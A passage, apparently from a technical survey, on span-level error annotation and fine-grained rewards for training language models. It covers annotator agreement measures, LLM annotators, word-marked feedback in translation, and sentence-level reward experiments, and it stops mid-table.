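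CH-Wang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because both of their tasks cover the same two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds. Choosing, marking spans in both answers and ticking reasons took 455 seconds, or 9% more. They explain that annotators already have to read a hard question and two long answers closely to choose. The 9% is therefore the time that marking adds after careful reading, and the increase would be much larger for someone who otherwise only clicks a thumbs-up. CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their method yields preference pairs more than nine times as fast, since a rewrite of each disliked span gives another pair, but they warn that not all pairs may be equally useful for training.

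More detailed annotation takes more time and money. Professional translation assessors often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A common formula then subtracts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler protocol, ESA, in which annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categories, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. On the same English–German translations, the typical time per passage was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM annotators were specialists and earned twice as much per hour as the ESA annotators. Because different people used each protocol, some of the time difference may come from the annotators rather than the protocol.

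### Agreement depends on the unit

The Canberra answer has three sentences, 19 words and one error, the founding date. Suppose three annotators read it. Annotator A marks "1788", B marks "founded in 1788", and C misses the date and wrongly marks "Australia" in the first sentence.

| Unit of comparison | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span | no match | no match |
| Any overlap | match | no match |
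| Characters (F1) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Words, marked or unmarked | 17 of 19 agree | 17 of 19 agree |
| Sentences, faulty or clean | 3 of 3 agree | 1 of 3 agree |
| Share of words marked | 5% and 16% | 5% and 5% |

A and B found the same error, but they disagree completely under a test that requires exact boundaries. F1 gives partial credit. It is twice the number of characters that both marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked, or 2 × 4 / (4 + 15) = 0.42. Word by word, A agrees with C as often as with B, because everyone leaves most words unmarked. If we record only how much of the answer each person marked, A and C look identical.

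Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, point out that Cohen's kappa requires a fixed list of items to label, whereas annotators who mark free spans also decide how many items there are and where they lie. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this a unitizing task and uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for it. Kasner and colleagues combine F1 with a measure called gamma, which finds the best pairing between two sets of spans and gives credit even for near misses that do not overlap.

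Neither F1 nor gamma gives credit when both annotators correctly leave a text unmarked. Kasner and colleagues therefore add a separate score for texts that at least one annotator left unmarked. It equals $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of marks the other annotator made, so the score is 1 if the other annotator also made no marks and 0.25 if they made three.

### How far annotators agree

Kreutzer and colleagues report an alpha of 0.201 between annotators for marks and 0.542 for corrections. When annotators saw the same sentence again, their agreement with themselves averaged 0.522 for marks and 0.820 for corrections. These figures compare the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, as in the last row of the table, so by this measure A and C would agree perfectly. The 0.201 is evidence that annotators differed in strictness, but it does not measure whether they marked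 the same words.

Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 300 answers. The workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or repetitive, 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether the answer was complete. Wu and colleagues based their segment sizes on these results.

These percentages include agreement by chance. About 48% of the sub-sentences in the training data have an error label, as do 32% of the sentences used to train the factuality model, and workers judged 75% of answers incomplete. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree about 50%, 57% and 62% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is roughly 0.66, 0.82 and 0.60. The middle figure is probably too high, because the factuality data leaves out some sentences with no marked factual error,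 which makes errors look more common than they were.

The conditions were also favourable. Wu and colleagues picked 15 workers from about 70 who took a qualification test, and showed them the source passages and a human-written answer. Before training the relevance model, they also dropped irrelevance marks that covered fewer than five words. Most of these marks carried little information or came from very strict workers.

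In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.47, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues report that annotators highlighted 115,000 words in 1,448 spans. The average span was 79 words, longer than a typical complete reference answer in the data of Wu and colleagues, which has about 65. Exact matching is an especially harsh test for spans this long, because two annotators could object to the same paragraph and still start or stop a few words apart.

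Professional translators also disagree a lot when marking errors. Kocmi and colleagues compared two MQM campaigns on the same translations. One produced 0.53 marks per passage and the other 3.37, a difference they attribute mainly to the different groups of annotators. About half of the errors overlapped by at least one character, but only 10% also had the same severity and category. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found a character F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35 between individual professional translators.

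For dense reward, giving one score per sentence removes most of the effect of annotators placing boundaries differently. But no choice of segment can correct for one annotator marking six times as many errors as another.

### What unmarked text means

CH-Wang and colleagues do not assume that annotators approve of text they leave unmarked, because an annotator might well endorse someone else's mark if asked. For the same reason, they treat low agreement on spans as information about the range of human preferences, not as noise.

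Riley and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment where professional translators reviewed existing error marks without knowing who had made them. The translators could keep, change or delete the marks, or add new ones.

| Share of the existing marks | Own marks | Another person's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
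| New marks added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

The translators accepted most of other people's marks, even though marks made independently overlapped little. This supports the claim that people endorse marks they would not have made themselves. But some of this acceptance was deference. Riley and colleagues also planted false marks on random words that no annotator had marked, and translators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, with one translator keeping 79%.

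When translators reviewed their own annotations, they deleted about a tenth of their marks and added another 30 to 41%. By their own later judgement, they had caught only about 70 to 75% of the errors the first time. The missed errors were oversights rather than differences in taste, so they are noise for a model trained on the marks. Annotators miss even obvious errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, so that one sentence ended in "squirrels tense". MQM annotators marked the nonsense in 76% of cases and ESA annotators in 56%, although ESA annotators could also lower the overall score without marking anything. Translation errors are more objective than likes and dislikes, so real differences in preference may explain more of the variation in CH-Wang and colleagues' data.

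What a learner should infer from an unmarked sentence depends on how thorough the annotator was. Suppose 30% of sentences are faulty, annotators never mark a good one, and they mark a faulty one with probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{unmarked})=\frac{0.3\,(1-q)}{0.3\,(1-q)+0.7}$$

If 30% of sentences are faulty and annotators catch 90% of those, an unmarked sentence has a 4% chance of being faulty. The chance is 11% if they catch 70%, and 23% if they catch only 30%, which is not much below the 30% base rate. The lack of a mark is always some evidence of quality, but the evidence is weak if annotators mark only the faults that strike them most.

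Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark every error, and their annotations are among the more thorough. If each worker flags 32 of every 100 sentences and two workers disagree on 8, then each flags about 28 of the 32 that the other flags, or 88%. Treating unmarked sentences as correct should therefore produce few wrong labels, apart from errors that both workers missed. Doing the same with the annotations of CH-Wang and colleagues would be much riskier, and it is safer to leave their unmarked text unlabeled.

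Annotations can have gaps even when workers are asked to mark every error. Wu and colleagues told workers not to fact-check text they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, and these marks made up 76% of all error spans. A sentence marked only as irrelevant may therefore be true or false, and Wu and colleagues left such sentences out when they trained the factuality model.

In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, the task affected how many sentences annotators left alone. They left 26.2% unmarked when marking errors but only 0.29% unchanged when correcting them, although the translations were of similar quality. Some of the difference is over-editing, since annotators also rewrote translations that were already adequate. Some may be errors they had no way to mark.

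### Errors with no words to mark

Annotators using Kreutzer and colleagues' marking tool could not mark a missing word or a wrong word order. In one example, the English sentence says that certain waters "would ordinarily support fish", and the German translation omits "ordinarily", so it is incomplete even if every word in it is correct. Several annotators asked for a way to mark missing words.

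In translation, ESA provides a special "missing" tag for omissions, and some versions of MQM let annotators mark the omitted words in the source text. Annotators still agree poorly on omissions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.36 between human annotators for omissions under MQM and 0.20 for missing content under ESA.

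Wu and colleagues had annotators mark missing facts in the source passages, which works only if someone can say what a complete answer contains. Their instructions treated background information as required only if it appeared in both the passages and the human-written reference answer. An open-ended request for advice has no set list of required facts. In the scheme of CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators can mark a span and tick "feels generic or incomplete" or a box for missing depth. These labels describe the problem, but they are attached to words already in the response, so a token penalty would make those words less likely without teaching the policy what to add.

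Other faults affect the whole text. In one dataset that Almaghout and colleagues studied, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. No single word was wrong, so annotators were instructed to record one error and score the translation zero.

### Language models as annotators

The human annotators followed that instruction almost unanimously, with an alpha above 0.90. The four language models that Almaghout and colleagues tested were given the same instruction but still scored the translations highly, because the translations were accurate, even though they were in the wrong variety of Arabic.

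The errors found by a model and a person also overlapped less than those found by two people. The table gives the F1 between two human annotators and the range of F1 scores between the four models and humans.

| Unit of comparison | Humans, MQM | Models, MQM | Humans, ESA | Models, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
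| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

Models came closest to the human figure on major errors in the MQM data, where the best nearly matched it. They did much worse on minor errors, which matter more as the texts get better. For missing content under ESA, their F1 was only 0.07 to 0.15.

Models were also unreliable at giving error positions, which dense reward depends on. Almaghout and colleagues asked models for each error's text and its character positions, and in at least 80% of cases the two did not match. The researchers ignored the positions and searched for the quoted text instead, using the first match. If a phrase appears twice, this method can mark the wrong occurrence.

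Kasner and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested six models on translation errors, errors in texts generated from data such as weather forecasts, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The models agreed only moderately with people overall, but they made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers, at a fraction of the cost. The two studies reach different conclusions partly because their human standards differ. Kasner and colleagues selected their crowdworkers with a qualification test, while the translation data of Almaghout and colleagues came mostly from professionals.

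Results also depend on the prompt. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines, the F1 of Llama 3.3 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. When they prompted it to reason step by step, its F1 fell to 0.09, because the model tended to produce arguments against marking an error and made only 0.8 marks per text instead of 2.4. The results may also soon be out of date. Almaghout and colleagues used four models whose training data ended between mid-2024 and late 2025, and ran two of them with reasoning switched off.

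For some languages, a model agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Almaghout and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model can replace human annotators. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two rounds of human annotation was close to zero or negative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round much more than with the other. That points to a problem with one of the human rounds, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models to flag such cases.

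A model can also draft marks for people to check. Riley and colleagues gave professional translators marks from two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The edited marks generally agreed better with carefully reviewed human marks than marks made from scratch did, and the work took 2 to 12% less time. The translators deleted 25 to 29% of the machine marks and added about twice as many as the systems had supplied.

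Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that machine suggestions raised the number of marks per passage from 0.5 to 1.6. They also cut the annotation budget by 24% by skipping passages that the machine judged free of errors. That saving is real only if those passages contain no errors. But in the data of Riley and colleagues, people working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did.

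## Translation experiments with simulated and real error markings

Machine translation was also the first field in which researchers trained models on marks of this kind. Translation data usually includes a human translation, called the reference, so a program can simulate an annotator's marks by comparing the model's output with it. Simulated marks cost nothing, and experimenters can deliberately add errors to them to see how much noise the training tolerates. They need real marks to test whether the method works with human errors and oversights.

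### Ratings that were no better than noise

A failure with ordinary ratings motivated these experiments. On eBay's Spanish site, users who hovered over a translated product title saw the English original and could give the translation one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected 69,412 rated titles for *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The experts also barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.12). Users gave one title for bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The users' stars may have reflected the photo, the product or the purchase as much as the translation.

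Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation model to make highly rated translations more likely. They measured the result with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the reference. The score fell from 28.38 before training to 28.19 after. It was also 28.19 when they trained the model with the ratings shuffled at random among the translations.

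The problem was with these particular ratings, not with whole-sentence scores in general. When the same method was given scores computed from references, BLEU rose to 30.19, compared with 28.20 when those scores were shuffled. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise argues that human judgements of complete translations can train a model if they are reliable enough.

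In the eBay experiment, training on the five-star translations as if they were references raised BLEU to 34.35, compared with 34.16 for a random selection of the same size and 34.47 for all the logged translations together. The model had never seen product titles before, and training on translated titles helped it whatever their rating.

Word-level rewards did have an effect on the same site, without anyone rating or marking translations. When a user searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, each word of the title that appeared in the query earned a reward of 1 and every other word earned 0. Compared with training on the same titles without these rewards, a score for matching the queries rose from 63.2 to 68.1, while BLEU hardly changed (34.39 to 34.52). The rewards changed what the model was trained to do, as well as which words received credit. Kreutzer and colleagues had to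 mix the word rewards with ordinary training, because otherwise the model would have learned to write only query words. Even so, in one title for "men women plastic shoe boxes", the trained model added a word from the query and left out "women".

### Likelihood training weighted by marks

Marie and Max proposed in 2015 that users select the correct parts of a translation, which an older type of translation system then used to improve the translation step by step. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same kind of selection as training data. They expected untrained users to highlight a good phrase more reliably than rate a sentence. They knew of no dataset with such highlights, so they simulated them.

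They started from a model trained on 2.7 million English–Spanish sentence pairs from outside e-commerce. This model translated the English side of 1.5 million e-commerce pairs. A program compared each translation with its reference, found the longest run of words that the two had in common, and marked that run as correct. Training then continued on the model's own translations, with the aim of maximising

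$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary likelihood training, which makes the given text more probable. The gradient has the same form as the direct weighting in the theory section, so no credit passes back to earlier words. The text, however, comes from a fixed log, and the model gets no feedback on the new translations it would write as it changes.

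Training skips words with a weight of zero rather than penalizing them. This applies to both wrong words and unmarked correct words, which remain in the context from which the model predicts the next word.

One model in the study translated the German sentence "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is above all"; the reference translation is "The crisis is over". The table shows the weight each word of the model's translation would receive in training under five rules, ignoring the full stop.

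| Rule | The | crisis | is | above | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (self-training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole sentence: 1 if over 33% of words are correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks: 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks: +0.5 if correct, −0.5 if wrong | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Share of correct words, given to every word | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

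The whole-sentence rule treats this translation the same as a perfect one. The third and fifth rows both add up to 3, so they differ only in how the weight is distributed.

### Gains from simulated marks

Petrushkov and colleagues ran the experiment on e-commerce text from English to Spanish and on news from German to English.

| Further training | English–Spanish BLEU | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
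| None (baseline) | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| Self-training, no feedback | 35.6 | 31.4 |
| Best whole-sentence rule | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Marks on any word found in the reference | 37.9 | 32.2 |
| Marks on the longest common run | 38.8 | 32.3 |

The total gain in Spanish was 6.1 points. Training on the new domain without feedback accounted for 2.9 of these, the best sentence-level feedback added 0.6, and error markings added another 2.6. In German–English news, error markings improved on sentence scores by only 0.7 points.

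Marking only the longest common run of words worked better than marking every matching word, although it never marks more words. Petrushkov and colleagues conclude that consecutive words are more useful than single ones. False marks may also explain part of the difference, since a common word such as "de" can occur in both texts by chance.

The 2.6-point gain does not isolate the effect of placement, because the word marks also carry more information from the reference. A program that marks words records a yes or no for each one, while the sentence rules reduce the whole comparison to one number. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain would remain if the weight were spread evenly over the sentence. Training directly on the references did better still, by another 3.8 points in Spanish and 2.0 in German–English.

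The crisis example shows how the marks help. "Vorüber" is rare in the feedback data, where it appears as "over" in the reference translations nine times. The original model got it right in three of those cases, and the program marked phrases such as "is over" as correct. After training on these marks, the model translated the test sentence correctly, while the self-trained model produced "above all". The method strengthens good translations that the model already produces sometimes. If the original model had mistranslated "vorüber" all nine times, the right word would never have received a positive weight.

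### Missing marks and wrong marks

Real users overlook things and make mistakes, so Petrushkov and colleagues added errors to the simulated marks. They either removed marks from correct words or moved some to incorrect words without changing the total number. The figures are for English–Spanish.

| Damage to the marks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 38.8 |
| 25% of the marks removed | 38.9 |
| 50% removed | 38.1 |
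| 75% removed | 36.7 |
| 10% of the marks on wrong words | 38.1 |
| 25% on wrong words | 37.2 |
| 50% on wrong words | 35.6 |

Losing a quarter of the marks made practically no difference, but putting a quarter of them on the wrong words lowered the score by 1.6 points. With half of the marks wrong, the model did no better than with self-training. It still beat the original baseline by 2.9 points, so a developer who compared only those two models would have credited the feedback with a gain that came entirely from the new domain.

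If people mark errors and training treats the rest as correct, any error they overlook is wrongly approved. This does more harm than overlooking something correct when people mark what is right, because that oversight only leaves out a mark.

Such noise may be low enough to tolerate, at least in professional annotations. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, report that marked errors cover an average of 11% of the tokens in professionally annotated English–German translations. If the professionals caught only 70% of the faulty words, the low end of the range implied by Riley and colleagues' reviews of existing marks, the missed ones would make up about 5% of the unmarked words, half the lowest noise level in the simulation.

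However, the simulated mistakes fell on random words, unlike many human mistakes. In the TED study of Kreutzer and colleagues, annotators correcting a translation that rendered the software name "cadnano" as "Caboano" left the wrong name in place. Random mistakes partly cancel out over a million sentences, but if most annotators overlook the same fluent error, more data reinforces that error in the model.

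### A thousand sentences with real marks

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first test with human marks. They fine-tuned the model that had produced the TED translations on 1,042 of the marked sentences. They gave unmarked words a weight of +0.5 and marked words a weight of −0.5, so training made the errors less likely. They compared this with the 1-or-0 weights of Petrushkov and colleagues, with random marks, and with a version that averaged the marks into a single weight for the whole sentence.

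The main measure was translation error rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. Lower is better. METEOR, like BLEU, rises with quality, but it also credits matching word stems and paraphrases.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
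| Human marks averaged over the sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Human marks, 1 or 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Human marks, +0.5 or −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Corrected sentences, one fifth of them | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Corrected sentences, all 1,035 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |

Training on the marks lowered TER by 1.2 points, as much as training on the full set of corrections. Annotators could produce only a fifth of the corrections in about the same time as the marks, and training on that fifth lowered TER by only 0.7 points. So real marks can train a model, even when annotators agree as little as they did in this study.

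The most informative control averaged the marks, so the model could not tell which words were wrong. Averaged marks still lowered TER by 1.0, five-sixths of the gain from localised marks. They kept a slightly smaller share of the METEOR gain, 1.1 of 1.5 points.

The remaining 0.2 points of TER overstate the value of knowing where the errors are, because the +0.5 and −0.5 weights also introduce penalties. The 1-or-0 weights allow a fairer comparison, since they give each sentence the same total as the averaged marks do. With those weights, TER differs by 0.1 points from the result with averaged marks, and BLEU is 0.1 points higher for the averaged marks. By these measures, marking which words were wrong gave almost no benefit over recording only how many were wrong.

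This reading assumes that the averaged weight is the share of correct words, but the formula Kreutzer and colleagues print divides the number of marked words by sentence length. Taken literally, it would give the largest weights to the worst translations. In that case, a TER of 57.6 would mean that even the number of errors hardly mattered.

The result for corrections was similar. When Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each correction to one number for its sentence, all three scores were identical to those from the full corrections.

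The experiment does not include plain self-training, which would give the same positive weight to every word of the same sentences. In the simulation, self-training accounted for nearly half of the gain. Random marks are the closest substitute here, and they lowered TER by 0.5, so some of the improvement probably comes from exposure to TED talks. The comparison is imperfect because each word had a 50% chance of being randomly marked, and human annotators marked words less often.

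Zhang and colleagues had enough professional error markings, on about 28,000 English–German translations, to compare skipping errors with penalising them. They measured quality with MetricX, a metric trained on human judgements for which lower is better. Training on the complete translations lowered the score from 4.20 to 3.57. Skipping the marked words lowered it to 3.49, and penalising them to 3.33. The largest further improvement, to 2.94, came from also skipping all the correct text after the first error, on the grounds that a better model would never encounter that context. This step made no difference in Chinese–English. The English–German gain is also hard to reconcile with a test by Petrushkov and colleagues, who replaced the unmarked words with random ones and saw only a small loss.

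### Limits of short sentences and reference scores

The sentence-average control is weaker evidence about long answers than it seems, because a translated sentence is the complete output in these experiments but would be one of many segments in a chatbot's answer. Averaging the marks over a sentence gives one score per sentence, which is roughly what the factuality model of Wu and colleagues provides. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore in effect compared word-level with sentence-level rewards, and both would count as dense reward in an answer of twenty sentences.

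An average also becomes less informative as the text grows. Suppose every word has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The share of wrong words then has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points in ten-word texts, about the length of an eBay title, but only 1.7 points in 300-word answers. Nearly all the long answers therefore get similar averages, which provide little training signal. Errors tend to cluster, so the real decline is less steep, but knowing where the errors are should still help more in long answers than it did here.

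Scoring against references can also penalize correct translations. A TED speaker says "I am a nomadic artist", and the model correctly translates this as "Ich bin ein nomadischer Künstler". The reference has "became" instead of "am" and uses the feminine form, which no one could infer from the sentence alone. The only word the two German sentences share is "Ich". A human annotator would find no errors to mark, but the simulation of Petrushkov and colleagues would mark only that word as correct, and BLEU and TER would both give the translation a poor score.

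Evaluating with BLEU favours simulated marks because they push the model towards the wording of references, which is what BLEU measures. Human marks push it towards any wording an annotator accepts, so BLEU doesn't capture part of the improvement. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the use of references hid a difference between training on marks and training on corrections. It could also have hidden a difference between localised and averaged marks.

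The human evaluation was inconclusive. On a sample of 120, three bilingual raters preferred translations from the model trained on error marks in 43.0% of cases and those from the baseline in 36.4%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They did not judge the model trained on averaged marks.

### Human marks in a prompt

Later work continued to use error markings as a training signal. For example, *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2023) adds a marking objective to ordinary supervised training. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the markings in a language model's prompt, without any training. Professional translators marked wrong words in German translations of software texts. The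 model was then given the English source, the translation with those words tagged, and five similar examples with reference translations, and was asked to write a better version.

Llama 13B changed 14.8% of the marked words when it was given the marks and 7.3% when it had to find the errors itself. Three of the researchers checked the 100 sentences with the most such changes and judged 67% of the results correct with marks and 32% without. BLEU rose only from 29.8 to 30.1, and TER got slightly worse, from 54.6 to 54.7. A large improvement at the marked words can therefore have almost no effect on reference scores, which makes the small differences between the TED models harder to interpret.

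The stronger GPT-3.5 changed 76.7% of the marked words even when the prompt did not show the marks, and 78.4% when it did. For this model, the marks mainly reduced needless editing, lowering the share of unmarked words it changed from 15.9% to 13.9%.

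## Controlled comparisons with human-labelled segments

In the translation experiments each output was a single sentence, so a score for the sentence was already a whole-response reward. With longer answers, researchers can compare a reward after each sentence with a single reward at the end, which is the comparison that matters for chatbots. Wu and colleagues compared the two in 2023 using GPT-2 large and T5-large, which each have under a billion parameters and are very small by current standards.

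### One toxicity scorer, two placements

The detoxification experiment compares two policies whose training differs mainly in where the reward is placed. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write harmless continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 web prompts that easily lead GPT-2 to write toxic text. All rewards came from Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of human-labelled examples. One policy received a single score for the finished text, and the other received the sentence rewards described earlier.

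In the test, each model generated four continuations per prompt, and only the most toxic one counted. Perplexity, the measure of fluency, was computed with a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and is lower when the text is more predictable to that model. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer word choice during generation.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
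| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The single reward cut toxicity by about a third, and the sentence rewards cut it by more than half. Extra human information can't explain the gap, because both policies learned from the same classifier and the toxicity part of the goal was the same for both.

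The runs differed in the strength of the KL penalty, which was three times as high for the single reward. Wu and colleagues found in their search that a stronger penalty lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so some of the toxicity gap may come from the penalty. But the weaker penalty alone should have made the policy with sentence rewards less fluent, and it was more fluent. Rewarding each sentence therefore seems to have improved the tradeoff between toxicity and fluency, at least with the settings that suited each reward best.

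The size of the gain is surprising because the continuations had at most 48 tokens. That is enough for two or three ordinary sentences, so dense placement added only one or two extra rewards per text. One possible reason for the gain is that Wu and colleagues used the smaller GPT-2 base for the value model to save memory, and theory predicts that dense rewards help most when the value model is weak. They stopped both runs after 200,000 sampled texts, so the gap might have narrowed with longer training.

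### From marks to three reward models

In the question-answering experiment, the model receives ambiguous factual questions along with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then answered another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, once each, and human workers marked the errors.

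The relevance and factuality models are both classifiers built on Longformer-base, a small encoder for long texts. A separator precedes each segment of the answer, and at each separator the model predicts whether a worker marked an error of its category anywhere in the segment that follows. Both models take the question and answer as input, and the factuality model also takes the passages. The reward used in training depends only on the predicted label, so a segment that narrowly passes earns the same +1 as one that passes with near certainty.

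Completeness needed another method because missing facts have no segment to label. For each question, a program matched every part of the worker's corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled. It did the same for four new answers from the starting model, then ranked those answers by how well their source sentences matched the correction's. The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers from this ranking, with the same loss as an ordinary preference model.

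Wu and colleagues trained the competing reward model on human choices between complete answers.

| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy on development data |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 15,438 sub-sentences | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% |

None of these models is very accurate. In the training data, a classifier that always predicted no error would be right for 52% of sub-sentences and 68% of sentences. All 20 sampled mistakes by the relevance model concerned background information, where people may disagree about what is useful. The factuality model often erred when a sentence heavily rephrased the passages instead of copying them, a weakness that a policy can exploit by copying more.

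### Fewer errors, but a narrow lead in overall quality

Wu and colleagues trained one policy with PPO on the weighted sum of the three reward models and another on the preference model. They also fine-tuned T5-large on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions, a far more expensive dataset.

For the human evaluation, the same workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. The fine-grained policy made fewer factual errors than the preference policy, and fewer errors of relevance, repetition and coherence. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, but it made answers less relevant and more repetitive. The reward models' scores on the full test set follow the same pattern. ROUGE, in the last column, measures word overlap with a human-written answer.

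| Policy | Sub-sentences passed as relevant | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fine-tuned on all human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

These scores are biased towards the fine-grained policy, since it was trained with the models that produce them. Even so, the preference policy achieved almost half of the fine-grained policy's gain in factuality.

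One test question asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden. The starting model wrote that Meighen held office from 1920 to 1926, although he was out of office for most of that time. The preference policy gave the correct dates and added a sentence about the years in which Meighen led his party, while the fine-grained policy gave only the correct dates.

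Workers also compared pairs of answers directly.

| Fine-grained policy against | Judged on | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Completeness | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned on all human answers | Completeness | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference policy | Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Preference policy | Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

On completeness, the fine-grained policy beat the preference policy 39 times and lost 19 times. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. On overall quality, it won 61 times and lost 49, and a split that uneven would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. Its lead in completeness over the model trained on all the human answers could also be due to chance.

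The fine-grained policy has a clear advantage on the categories it was trained for, and at most a small one on the overall judgement that the preference policy was trained for. We would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from changing the objective. Still, the preference policy had no advantage even on its own objective.

### Rewards that pull against each other

The size of the gain also depends on the reward weights. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed. The middle row shows the policy from the main comparison.

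| Relevance weight | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

Three policies with different relevance weights answered a question about when the French joined the American Revolution. The policy with the highest weight wrote three sentences, about secret shipments in 1775, the alliance of 1778, and aid from Spain and the Netherlands. The one with the middle weight added that Britain then declared war on France, and the one with the lowest weight also named the two treaties that led to the declaration.

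Changing this one weight moved factuality by ten points, while the gap between the preference policy and the main fine-grained policy is only 3.5 points. With the weight at 0.4, the fine-grained policy scores below the preference policy on both factuality and completeness. The fine-grained policy's advantage in every category therefore depends on a good choice of weights. Wu and colleagues used a grid search to choose a combination that let all three rewards rise during training, whereas the preference policy had no such weights to tune.

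The rewards also conflict during training. The relevance reward rises quickly in the first 250 steps and then declines, while the completeness reward does the reverse. Wu and colleagues compare the two to precision and recall. Leaving out doubtful material makes an answer more precise but less complete. The factuality reward rises throughout training.

The clearest evidence of competition comes from removing one reward model at a time. These figures are for the development set.

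| Reward models in training | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
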